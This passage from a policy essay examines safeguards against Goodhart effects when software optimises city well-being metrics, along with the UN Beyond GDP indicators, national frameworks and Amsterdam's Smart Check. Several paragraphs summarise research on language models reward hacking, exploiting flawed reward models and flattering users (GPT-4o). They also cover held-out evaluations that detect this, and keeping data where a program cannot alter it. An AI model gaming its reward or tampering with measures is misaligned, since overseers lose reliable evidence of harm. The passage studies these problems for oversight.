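where *S* is the steepest rate at which the proxy could rise. If θ is at most 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5, and the program stops once the proxy is rising at less than half its steepest rate. Until then, every objective within 30 degrees of the proxy is still improving.

The rule prevented the fall in every test, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the problem. The program stops as soon as any objective within the angle might get worse, even though the true one would usually have kept improving. Someone also has to estimate the angle. If the council believes the measure is within 10 degrees of flourishing and the real angle is 40, the program may do as much harm as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding such a fall is essential.

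A simpler rule shows how much depends on this judgement. The council refuses any step that adds less than a set limit to the score, but it cannot tell from the scores which limit is right. Suppose the program in the twelve-unit example starts with 1 unit each for health and money, and moves one more unit to each of them at every step. The five steps add 0.83, 0.64, 0.54, 0.47 and 0.43 to the score. If the limit is 0.6, the council stops the program after two steps, at the best possible flourishing of 6.93. If the limit is 0.4, it allows all five steps, and flourishing ends at 4.90.

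One alternative is to look for signs of reward hacking, in which the program exploits flaws in its score. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of this kind to decide when to stop training Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Stopping early substantially improved the model's answers, again as judged by GPT-4, and worked better than the usual precaution of penalising the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

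### Treating the stated objective as evidence

The safeguards so far leave the objective as the council wrote it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system should treat the stated objective as evidence of what its designers want, and interpret it based on the situations they had in mind. This addresses extremal Goodhart, where a program reaches situations in which nobody has checked the metric.

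In their main example, an engineer programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps with grass and dirt, but the real world also has lava, which her objective doesn't mention. A robot that takes the objective literally may drive straight through. The alternative starts from an assumption about how people write objectives:

probability of the stated objective ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the tests)

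The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how competent the designer is. The robot uses this formula to infer which objectives she might really have. Since no test map contained lava, an objective that penalises lava fits the evidence as well as one that ignores it. The robot then chooses the route with the best worst-case result across these objectives, which goes round the lava.

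Suppose a council tests its program on budgets from the past ten years, none of which closed a library. The results would be the same whether the council valued its libraries at 0, 1 or 3 points. Closing all the libraries would free enough money to raise the measured score by 2 points, while the best budget that keeps them open would raise it by 1. A program that considers only the measured score would close them. But if the libraries are worth 3 points, closing them would cause a net loss of 1 point, so a cautious program would choose the budget that keeps them open or ask the council.

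In simulations, the cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it could tell the types of terrain apart. It did worse when its only information about the terrain came from software that sorted everything into the three types the designer had thought of. A program whose only information about residents comes from the categories in council records could have similar trouble.

Caution can also rule out good options. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar lava. Its choices also depend on the reference point, and in their comparison it did best when each route was measured against what it would typically have met on the test maps. If a council used its existing budget as the reference, the program would tend to leave things as they are, which would not help Mrs Clarke if that budget is what keeps her on the third floor.

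The method also requires the council to record the cases people considered when they chose the weights, as well as the weights themselves, because a program can't otherwise identify what they overlooked. The public never saw the American lung score's curve for blood type, so a system of this kind should have treated that curve as unsettled.

The program also needs a range of possible objectives to consider, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it will perform badly if none of them is close to the true one. Minority views and rejected proposals from a consultation are therefore worth keeping. The researchers also expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential. For a city, this would mean having a panel of residents to answer them when the program proposed something no one had foreseen.

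*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true objective, but a city's residents may have no common objective. In the earlier example of three equal groups, two preferred programme A and the third strongly preferred programme B. If the software treats the groups' weights as three guesses about one objective and plans for the worst case, it chooses B, because the third group would rate A at only 2.6. That may be fair, but it effectively gives a veto to whichever group stands to lose most. The council should adopt such a rule openly instead of letting it in as a technical precaution.

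An easier way to represent uncertainty is to build several models of what people want and distrust options that the models rate very differently. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that these groups of models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Models built from the same survey, for example, will all miss the people it didn't reach.

### Measures the program never sees

All these methods rely on guesses about how the measure fails. A held-back measure can test those guesses. It is an indicator of the same domain from a different source, which the program never receives and which doesn't affect any manager's pay. Improvement on the target can't replace this check. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains that when a chatbot trains against a flawed reward model, the reward keeps rising, and the usual measure of how far the chatbot has moved from its original behaviour can stay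 within its limit. Only a separate evaluation reveals that the chatbot is getting worse, and developers often skip that evaluation or run it only at the end.

Suppose a city uses its service records to score residents' relationships, and lets a program raise the score in half of its districts, chosen by lottery. Every quarter, independent interviewers ask residents whether they have someone to turn to when they are in trouble.

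| Quarter | Target score, program districts | Has someone to turn to, program districts | Has someone to turn to, other districts | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6.0 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 1 | 6.2 | 72% | 70% | +2 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 73% | 71% | +2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 71% | 71% | 0 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 68% | 71% | −3 |

The target metric rises steadily all year. The interview results rise with it for two quarters and then fall. Perhaps the program first introduced lonely people to each other, and later filled their weeks with brief group events that counted as contacts but left less time for friends.

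The council should decide beforehand how large a divergence will stop the program, because by the fourth quarter officials will have a year of rising scores to defend. With 2,000 interviews in each group, chance alone can easily move the difference by 2 points between quarters. A sensible rule would be to stop if, over two quarters, the target rises and the difference falls by more than 4 points. This rule would first stop the program in the fourth quarter, when the difference has fallen by 5 points since the second. With only 500 interviews in each group, the limit would have to be about 8 points, so the program would continue. The council should also decide beforehand what happens after a stop. Returning to the second quarter's settings would be better than switching everything off, since some residents depend on the visits.

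The other districts show what would have happened without the program. A recession might cause people everywhere to lose touch with friends, and without those districts for comparison, the city would blame the program. A staggered rollout like the one Ruan and colleagues describe allows this comparison only until every unit has the system. A city that wants to keep making the comparison has to leave a few districts out and accept that they may miss real benefits.

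A held-back measure should cover something the target doesn't. Ruan and colleagues also observe that a person's loneliness score can stay the same while she spends fewer hours with people she loves, has fewer people to call when ill, or loses intimacy in her remaining relationships. A second loneliness questionnaire might miss all of these changes.

Researchers have begun to use the same comparison in training language models. *Predictable GRPO* (2026) plots progress on the training reward against progress on a held-out objective and treats the gap as a direct measure of reward hacking. In two small models, progress on the held-out objective lagged throughout training. *EvalStop* (2026) uses separate evaluations to decide when to end training. Checking after every 5% of the planned training saved 24% of the computing work by stopping runs that had begun to go wrong, while checking after every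 30% saved less than 1%. A council that surveys residents only once a year may likewise discover a problem after it has already caused harm.

These results are encouraging, but the experiments on softer selection, early stopping and held-out objectives used small language models, mostly with 1 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training). They don't show how well the safeguards would restrain a much more capable program. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) gives some reason for concern. It reports that, of two related DeepSeek models tested for reward hacking, the one with additional reinforcement learning exploited flaws in 13.9% of cases and the other in 0.6%. This is only one family of models, but it suggests that the city should keep the interview data where the program can't read or change them.

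A held-back measure also becomes less reliable the more it is used to make choices. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that any measure that decides when training stops comes under optimisation pressure. Suppose a council tries 20 equally good versions of its program and keeps the one with the best interview results. If chance typically moves each result by 0.05 points, the winner will look about 0.09 points better than it is. The council may also want to add the interview question to the target, since a broader target usually does less harm, but it then needs a new measure to hold back.

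Open-ended interviews can find problems that no indicator covers. They are most useful with the residents whose scores rose most, because the largest measurement errors tend to be in those scores. If a problem affects one in 20 of these residents, 30 interviews have a 79% chance of including at least one person affected, but the chance falls to 14% if it affects one in 200. The interviewers' findings must also be grounds for stopping the program. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

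### Harms in domains nobody measures

None of these safeguards fixes a harm in a domain that nobody has thought to measure. The council can't set a floor for that domain, include it among the possible objectives or hold back an indicator of it. *EvalSafetyGap* cites research showing that whatever a finite evaluation omits can stay neglected even when no agent is malicious, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies.

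Quantilisation and early stopping give some protection because they keep the program close to ordinary budgets, which support many things that no indicator covers. But if each year's budget becomes the starting point for the next, they only slow the damage. A program limited to cutting a service by 2% a year can still remove a third of it in 20 years.

An open interview may reveal such a loss because residents can raise things nobody asked about. But they have to notice the loss first, and people may not notice one that happened slowly or that their neighbours share.

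## Who decides which metrics count, and who can change them

A resident can tell an interviewer about a loss that no indicator covers, but the metric won't change unless somebody has the authority to change it. That authority covers at least six separate decisions, and a body that handles one of them well may handle another badly, though people usually argue about whether experts or the public should have it.

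### Six decisions

Someone has to choose the domains, the indicators for each domain, the weights, the floors, the data sources and the rule for revising them. The table shows one reasonable way for a city to divide these choices.

| Decision | Who prepares it | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | A citizens' panel, with researchers | The elected council |
| Indicators | Statisticians, with people whose lives the indicators describe | The statistical office, which publishes its reasons |
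| Weights | An expert panel that shows what several sets of weights would do | The elected council |
| Floors | The groups most at risk, with lawyers | The council, within limits set by national law |
| Data | The statistical office | The statistical office |
| Revision rule | Lawyers and auditors | The council, before the system starts |

Domains, weights and floors determine which residents lose out when their interests conflict. Elected councillors should set them because residents can vote councillors out. But few councillors would have spotted the flaw in the American lung score, which was in a technical curve rather than the weights. Before approving any weights, a council should ask to see how the whole formula affects particular people.

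Statistical offices know how to collect comparable data, and their reputation suffers if they publish a bad figure, but they tend to prefer what they already measure. Expert panels can estimate how many people a set of weights would help or harm, but they have no special authority on how much a friendship is worth. A citizens' panel has a better claim to judge that. Still, forty residents who meet for four weekends are not accountable to anyone afterwards, so they should give their advice to people who are.

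The agency that runs the system knows which rules its staff can apply, and it should be able to object to an unworkable one, but it shouldn't choose the measure used to judge it. The vendor has the weakest claim but often has a lot of influence through the software's default settings. Suppose a supplier's program replaces missing survey answers with the city average. If Mrs Clarke's niece had never filled in a form for her, the program would have treated Mrs Clarke as fairly contented, with no particular needs. No councillor voted for that rule, and few would know it existed. The contract should require the supplier to list every such default and let the city change it.

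The rule for revising the weights affects all the other decisions. A council that can change the weights the day before it publishes the results can nearly always report progress, but a ten-year ban on changes would leave mistakes uncorrected for that long. The lung committee corrected its curve about six months after the score's launch, which shows the value of being able to act quickly.

Suspending an indicator should be easier than replacing one. An auditor or a residents' panel could suspend an indicator that was causing harm. Replacing it would require consultation, a council vote and a two-year period when statisticians publish the old and new measures side by side. Lowering a minimum standard could require a two-thirds majority, since the people it protects are often too few to win an ordinary vote.

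### The UN's list of 31 indicators

The United Nations is trying to agree on a similar division of labour for whole countries. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, its member states asked for a limited set of indicators to complement GDP. The secretary-general, António Guterres, appointed 14 experts in May 2025, led by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. The group published its proposals a year later. Nobody has suggested using these indicators as an objective for software, but a government looking for such an objective might find them a convenient place to start.

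*Counting What Counts* (2026), by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, defines progress as equitable, inclusive and sustainable well-being and divides its dashboard into four parts.

| Part | Number of indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Conflict deaths; experience of discrimination; greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income; healthy life expectancy; life satisfaction; loneliness; safe drinking water |
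| Equity and inclusion | 6 | The richest 1%'s share of wealth; women's hourly earnings relative to men's; overlapping deprivations |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Produced capital; trust in other people; environmental assets |

Nearly half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015. The experts preferred indicators that many countries already produce regularly. This makes the list easier to adopt, but it also lets earlier decisions about data influence what counts as progress now. Life satisfaction is one of the 31 indicators, and none covers meaning or character, two of VanderWeele's six domains.

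The experts also say that torture, forced disappearances and similar violations cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics, and that countries need legal commitments and qualitative monitoring as well as indicators. A council should likewise keep some rights outside its index, because including them would imply that enough progress elsewhere could make up for a violation.

The list is longer than some participants wanted. An event at a UN trade conference in October 2025 had emphasised the need for 15 to 20 indicators. Every addition makes the list harder to fill with current data, since some countries lack the surveys to measure trust or loneliness, and several indicators currently appear two to four years late. A budget program that relied on such figures would often respond to conditions that predate its last few decisions.

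### How the UN consulted the public

The experts published an interim report in November 2025 and invited comments online. The United Nations' *Survey* asked people what matters to them and what they thought of the proposed domains. It accepted answers in the six official UN languages, but most people in the world have a different first language. The survey ran from 5 to 30 November, according to Atiq and Bizikova, writing for the International Institute for Sustainable Development.

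The United Nations' *Consultations by the High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP* describes a "months-long" consultation that reached over 6,000 stakeholders, but it also refers to "hundreds of inputs". Both figures can be right if most of the people reached did not reply. Britain's national debate on well-being drew about 34,000 contributions.

Respondents broadly supported the three themes of well-being, equity and sustainability. They wanted a clearer explanation of how the themes fit together, more attention to the environment, and money and training for countries with weak statistical offices. The UN says these comments influenced the final report, particularly on the environment. However, experts had drafted the framework before the survey, and the UN's summary does not list the indicators that the public added or removed. The survey looks more like a check for serious objections than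 a public choice of metrics.

Organisations had more opportunities to take part. More than 200 representatives of charities, universities, businesses and international bodies joined an online meeting in July 2026. A further call for contributions, which closed in August, drew more than 160 submissions from governments and others. Such groups can speak for people who would never find a UN survey, although most of those people have no way to replace the groups that speak for them.

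### States, statisticians and the headline number

UN member states began discussing the report on 7 May 2026, the day it was launched. The UN's software-generated transcript of the meeting shows an early disagreement about who should control the list of indicators. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large alliance of developing countries, called for a political process driven by member states. New Zealand, speaking also for Canada and Australia, argued that the General Assembly should not renegotiate individual indicators and wanted to hand the dashboard to the UN Statistical Commission, where countries' chief statisticians meet.

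The dispute was partly about money, because a group of middle-income countries wanted the new measures to influence who gets cheap loans and technical help. Their incomes can make them look too well off for aid, although many of the world's poor live there. New Zealand and its two partners did not want this to be the dashboard's main purpose, because other indices already inform such decisions. Small island states also worried that the process would reopen work on an existing index of vulnerability. Choosing an indicator that can affect a country's loans is a political decision, even when the arguments are statistical.

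Spain, which was co-leading the talks with Guyana, circulated an elements paper on 4 September. According to the United Nations (2026) summary, the paper envisages a limited set of internationally comparable indicators that countries can adapt. Member states would keep political direction, and national statistical offices would do the technical work with policymakers. The measures could eventually inform development finance. The paper leaves the form of the governing arrangements open.

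This division of labour is sensible but incomplete, because a technical choice can have political effects, as the disagreement over a headline number shows. Some contributors want no headline number, some want a few headline measures, and others want a single composite index. The experts couldn't agree either, and offered two illustrations instead.

The first starts with household income per person and adjusts it for inequality. The adjustment would lower the figure for a country that is less equal than the world median in a base year, and raise it for a country that is more equal. The experts mention several possible measures of inequality, including the share of income that goes to the richest 1% and the Gini coefficient, which summarises the whole distribution. If most people in a country have similar incomes but a few families are extremely rich, using the Gini coefficient might raise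 the country's figure, while using the top 1%'s share might lower it. There is no technical reason to prefer one result.

The second illustration makes further reductions for poor results in areas such as health and the environment. It requires weights that reflect people's preferences, which the experts acknowledge researchers have not yet derived for many areas. They also call the equal weights in the Human Development Index "essentially arbitrary", and warn that weights from experts or public consultations depend on how organisers frame the questions and whose views they hear.

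Supporters of a single headline number think GDP will keep its place without one. United Nations University argues that scattered indicators often become secondary priorities and fail to steer decisions. *Progressing Beyond GDP* (Samans, Ben Rouin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called Gross National Sustainable Development. At a July event reported by IISD, George Gray Molina of the UN Development Programme recalled that some people had hoped for a single index, and he suggested that one could evolve later.

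A single number would probably attract more attention. It would also be easier to put into an AI system's objective, which is a reason for governments to settle the weights in public before they publish one. For speeches and newspapers, a few headline measures would be a reasonable compromise because they leave the trade-offs visible.

The talks resumed on 10 November 2026, with Malaysia replacing Guyana. The two countries leading them released a roadmap that begins with thematic discussions and further consultations, and leads towards negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. States had therefore still not agreed on the indicators, a headline number or a body to govern them. Some countries are going ahead without an agreement. Mexico had matched 21 of the 31 indicators to its own data by July, and in October UN agencies invited interested countries to sessions on developing and using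 such measures.

### Wales, New Zealand and Ireland

*Counting what counts*, a summary by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, says the report calls for governments to use the indicators in planning and budgeting. Wales, New Zealand and Ireland have each tried to connect well-being measures to government decisions, using different legal arrangements.

Wales has the strongest legal framework of the three. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 sets seven goals, including a healthier Wales, a more equal Wales and a thriving Welsh language, and requires public bodies to set objectives that contribute to them. Only new legislation can change the goals because they are in the Act. The national indicators are easier to update, since ministers choose them after consulting an independent Future Generations Commissioner and others. Ministers increased the number of indicators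 from the original 46 to 50 in 2021.

The best-known spending decision associated with the Act is the 2019 cancellation of a planned motorway around Newport, which would have cost well over £1 billion. A planning inspector had supported the road, while the commissioner opposed it as conflicting with the Act. The first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it because of its cost, and said he would have rejected it for its effect on the environment even if the money had been available. The Act gave opponents legal terms for their objections and the support of a public official. But it did not determine the result, and no indicator showed that the road would make Wales worse off.

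The Act gives individuals little help in court. When campaigners tried to use it to stop the closure of a secondary school in the Afan valley, a High Court judge refused permission for the case to proceed and described the duty as general and aspirational. A resident can point out that a decision conflicts with the goals, but will usually have to rely on the commissioner, auditors or politicians to act.

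New Zealand's Labour-led government presented a "Wellbeing Budget" in 2019, asked ministers to show how their proposals served a small set of priorities, and announced NZ$1.9 billion for mental health. In 2020 Parliament amended the Public Finance Act to require governments to explain how well-being objectives had guided the budget, and the Treasury to report on the state of well-being at least every four years.

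Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of a well-being approach accompanying a large change in spending. But an official inquiry had already called for better mental health care, and Labour had promised to improve it, so much of the money might have been spent anyway. The law let each government choose its own objectives. The National-led coalition that took office in late 2023 dropped the "Wellbeing Budget" label and emphasised the cost of living, public services and restraint in spending. Critics can say that the duty was too weak to preserve the policy, but defenders can reply that voters had chosen a different government, and that a law locking in Labour's priorities would have been much less democratic.

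Ireland's framework rests on government policy rather than a statute like the Welsh one. Its 2026 report still uses 35 indicators across 11 dimensions, such as housing, time use, health and civic engagement. The government publishes a yearly analysis using data from the statistics office, and officials have classified public spending by the dimensions it serves. This classification can show which dimensions receive little money, but it describes spending that ministers have already approved. There is no clear example of an indicator changing how much they spent.

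The evidence that any of these frameworks changed spending is fairly weak, because well-being was one of several reasons for New Zealand's mental health package and the Welsh road decision. Neither government allocated money by formula. This makes the frameworks disappointing as ways to change policy, but it also means their flaws did far less damage than they could if an automated program used the same indicators to set budgets.

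### The independence of people who measure

A metric that influences decisions gives politicians a reason to pressure the people who calculate it. On 1 August 2025, President Trump ordered the dismissal of Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth in July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Trump said the figures had been rigged but offered no evidence.

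Large revisions can be embarrassing without being dishonest. The bureau publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then revises it as more answers arrive. A government that wants fewer revisions can wait longer for the figures or pay for a better survey, but replacing the commissioner does not address the cause.

McEntarfer was dismissed even though she had been appointed for a four-year term. Later commissioners now have a reason to fear publishing bad employment figures, and the public has a reason to doubt any improvement they report. The dismissal doesn't show that anyone falsified American employment data before or after it, whereas officials in Argentina did alter the inflation rate.

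A city that used life satisfaction in its budgets would need stronger protection for its statisticians. It could let the mayor remove the chief statistician only for misconduct, with published reasons and the approval of a body the mayor does not control. The statistics office would announce publication dates a year ahead, and outside researchers could check the anonymised survey answers. Britain has a partial model in the UK Statistics Authority, which reports to Parliament rather than through a minister.

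Independence also depends on money. The Hot or Cool Institute's *Data harmonisation and collection for wellbeing and sustainability indicators*, which draws on interviews, finds that well-being frameworks have often lasted longer where statistical offices had strong autonomy and worked with civil society and academics. It also finds that many offices have limited budgets and must by law maintain economic statistics first. A government can therefore weaken an inconvenient measure by not funding the survey, which attracts less attention than dismissing an official.

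A chief statistician who is hard to remove should decide whether an indicator is accurate and when to publish it, but she should not choose the city's goals. If she also set the weight given to each indicator, residents would have no practical way to change priorities they disliked.

### The charge of technocracy

Critics of well-being policy worry about that kind of unaccountable power. They argue that experts present contested judgements about a good life as technical findings, so people who disagree appear to be mistaken about the facts. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the American philosopher David Estlund argues more generally that knowing better does not by itself give anyone a right to rule. A psychologist may know more than Mrs Clarke about what usually makes people happy, but that does not give the psychologist a right to decide what Mrs Clarke should value.

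Part of this criticism applies to the UN process. Its experts consulted widely, but they chose the indicators themselves, and almost nobody outside government can vote on the result. At the July event, Otto Saki of the Ford Foundation warned against treating implementation as a purely technocratic exercise and said that metrics should reflect what societies value. A parliament could address some of this concern by debating and amending the list before its government adopts it.

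Defenders of expert judgement reply that the public can choose a bad or unjust measure. If Oregon's telephone ratings reflected stereotypes about disabled people, as the federal government feared, asking more Oregonians would only have measured the stereotypes more precisely. A city's residents might vote to measure neighbourhood quality by the absence of homeless hostels, and the council could then improve its score by driving homeless people away.

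Experts can also protect a measure from short-term politics. If every new majority replaces the indicators, nobody can tell whether people's lives have improved over ten years. A specialist may notice that a popular indicator is easy to manipulate or rises when people give up asking for help.

These replies justify some limits on majorities, but not giving experts the whole decision. Experts make mistakes too, as the lung committee did. The most important thing is that the people who suffer from a mistake can correct it. Residents can object to an expert's measure if they can inspect it and their council can overrule it. A hostel resident who loses a vote needs a different protection, such as a law against discrimination that courts will enforce.

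The two sides can therefore agree on more than they usually do. Experts should be able to say publicly that a proposed measure is inaccurate, and courts should be able to block one that violates people's rights. Experts and judges can have these powers without writing the list of metrics themselves. People will still sometimes disagree about whether a measure is unjust or merely mistaken, so a city has to decide in advance who settles those disputes.

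### Minorities and people not yet born

Rights laws usually set a minimum, and the choice of metric can disadvantage a minority without breaking them. If wheelchair users make up 1% of a city's residents and a new transport budget lowers their life satisfaction by 2 points, the city's average falls by only 0.02. A tiny gain for everyone else would hide that loss. The UN's experts therefore want countries to break down their data by characteristics such as disability, age, sex and ethnicity, and to identify people who face several deprivations at once.

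Separate figures help only if somebody has to respond to them. The council could require a public review whenever a group's results fall by more than an agreed amount. It should also let small groups start a review. If a city of 100,000 requires 5,000 signatures, its 1,000 wheelchair users can't start one without outside support. A rule that accepts signatures from 10% of an affected group would let 100 of them do so. They would get a hearing but no veto, since the change they want might leave another minority worse off.

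Future people cannot agree to a choice of metrics, and surveys of life satisfaction leave them out. A program that maximised this year's answers could therefore spend money meant for flood defences on more popular services. The UN's experts try to represent later generations by measuring what they will inherit, including infrastructure, skills, trust, institutions and the natural world.

Adding these together would again let gains in one offset losses in another. The experts warn of a "sustainability mirage", in which growing economic wealth hides ecological damage. A city could replace a wetland with an office block and report that its total capital had risen. Setting minimum levels for particular natural assets would prevent this, but the council would still have to decide which losses are acceptable and which are irreversible.

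Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner as well as wellbeing indicators. The commissioner can review public bodies and recommend changes, and a body that rejects a recommendation needs a good reason. No commissioner can know what people will want in 2080, and she might mistake her own preferences for theirs. Given that uncertainty, a power to demand reasons is reasonable. It makes today's officials justify the burdens they leave to others, while elected politicians keep the final decision and later residents can still change the metric as their circumstances change.

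### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, welfare recipients challenged the purpose of an algorithm before the city used it. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* jointly reported in June 2025 that the city had developed a model called Smart Check to identify welfare applications that should be investigated for possible errors or fraud. The city hoped the model would be fairer to applicants than caseworkers were and would help avoid unnecessary investigations.

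To try to make the model fair, its developers left out characteristics such as gender and nationality, chose a type of model that people could inspect, and sought outside advice. Testing still showed that the model wrongly flagged some groups, including people with non-Dutch nationality, more often than others. The developers then weighted the training cases differently to reduce this bias.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates. Its members strongly objected to treating people in need with suspicion, and better-balanced errors would not have answered that objection. The city could have used similar technology for another purpose, such as finding residents who were entitled to help but had not claimed it, but this would have required changing the system's objective rather than improving its accuracy.

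Amsterdam went ahead with a pilot in 2023. The model was biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did not reduce the number of investigations or identify problem cases better than caseworkers did, and the city then abandoned it.

The Participation Council could advise the city but had no power to stop the pilot, and the city ended the project because of the pilot's results. The council's opposition may have made politicians more willing to give up, but it is hard to tell how much. If the model had performed well, Amsterdam might have kept an objective that representatives of the people it affected had rejected. The city deserves credit for testing the system, letting outsiders examine it and stopping when it failed.

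Ordinary appeals would not have settled the dispute either. The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, generally lets people request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision when a fully automated decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. These rights help an applicant whose income the system recorded wrongly, but they do much less for one whose record is correct but who thinks the city is using the wrong standard, because a reviewer who applies the same standard will reach the same result.

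Mrs Clarke would face this difficulty if the city allocated its ground-floor flat by life satisfaction. On appeal, an official could confirm that she had rated her life 8 and that the program had ranked her correctly. She would also need a way to argue that the rating is a poor measure of her need.

People can sometimes challenge a government system in court. In 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined personal data to detect possible welfare fraud, after civil society groups and a trade union sued. The judges found that the legislation behind it did not adequately protect people's privacy. A ruling like this can end a harmful system for everyone, which an individual appeal seldom does. But getting one takes years and money, and it doesn't settle what a better system should aim at.

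A city could instead send appeals about the measure to a panel that includes people in the applicants' position, which would be cheaper. The panel could suspend an indicator while the council reconsidered it, and the council would have to reply in public within, say, 60 days. Officials would also record the reason for every appeal. If five housebound applicants lost their cases because they had rated their lives too highly, the panel would review the indicator. In the meantime, a housing officer would need the authority to offer Mrs Clarke the flat.
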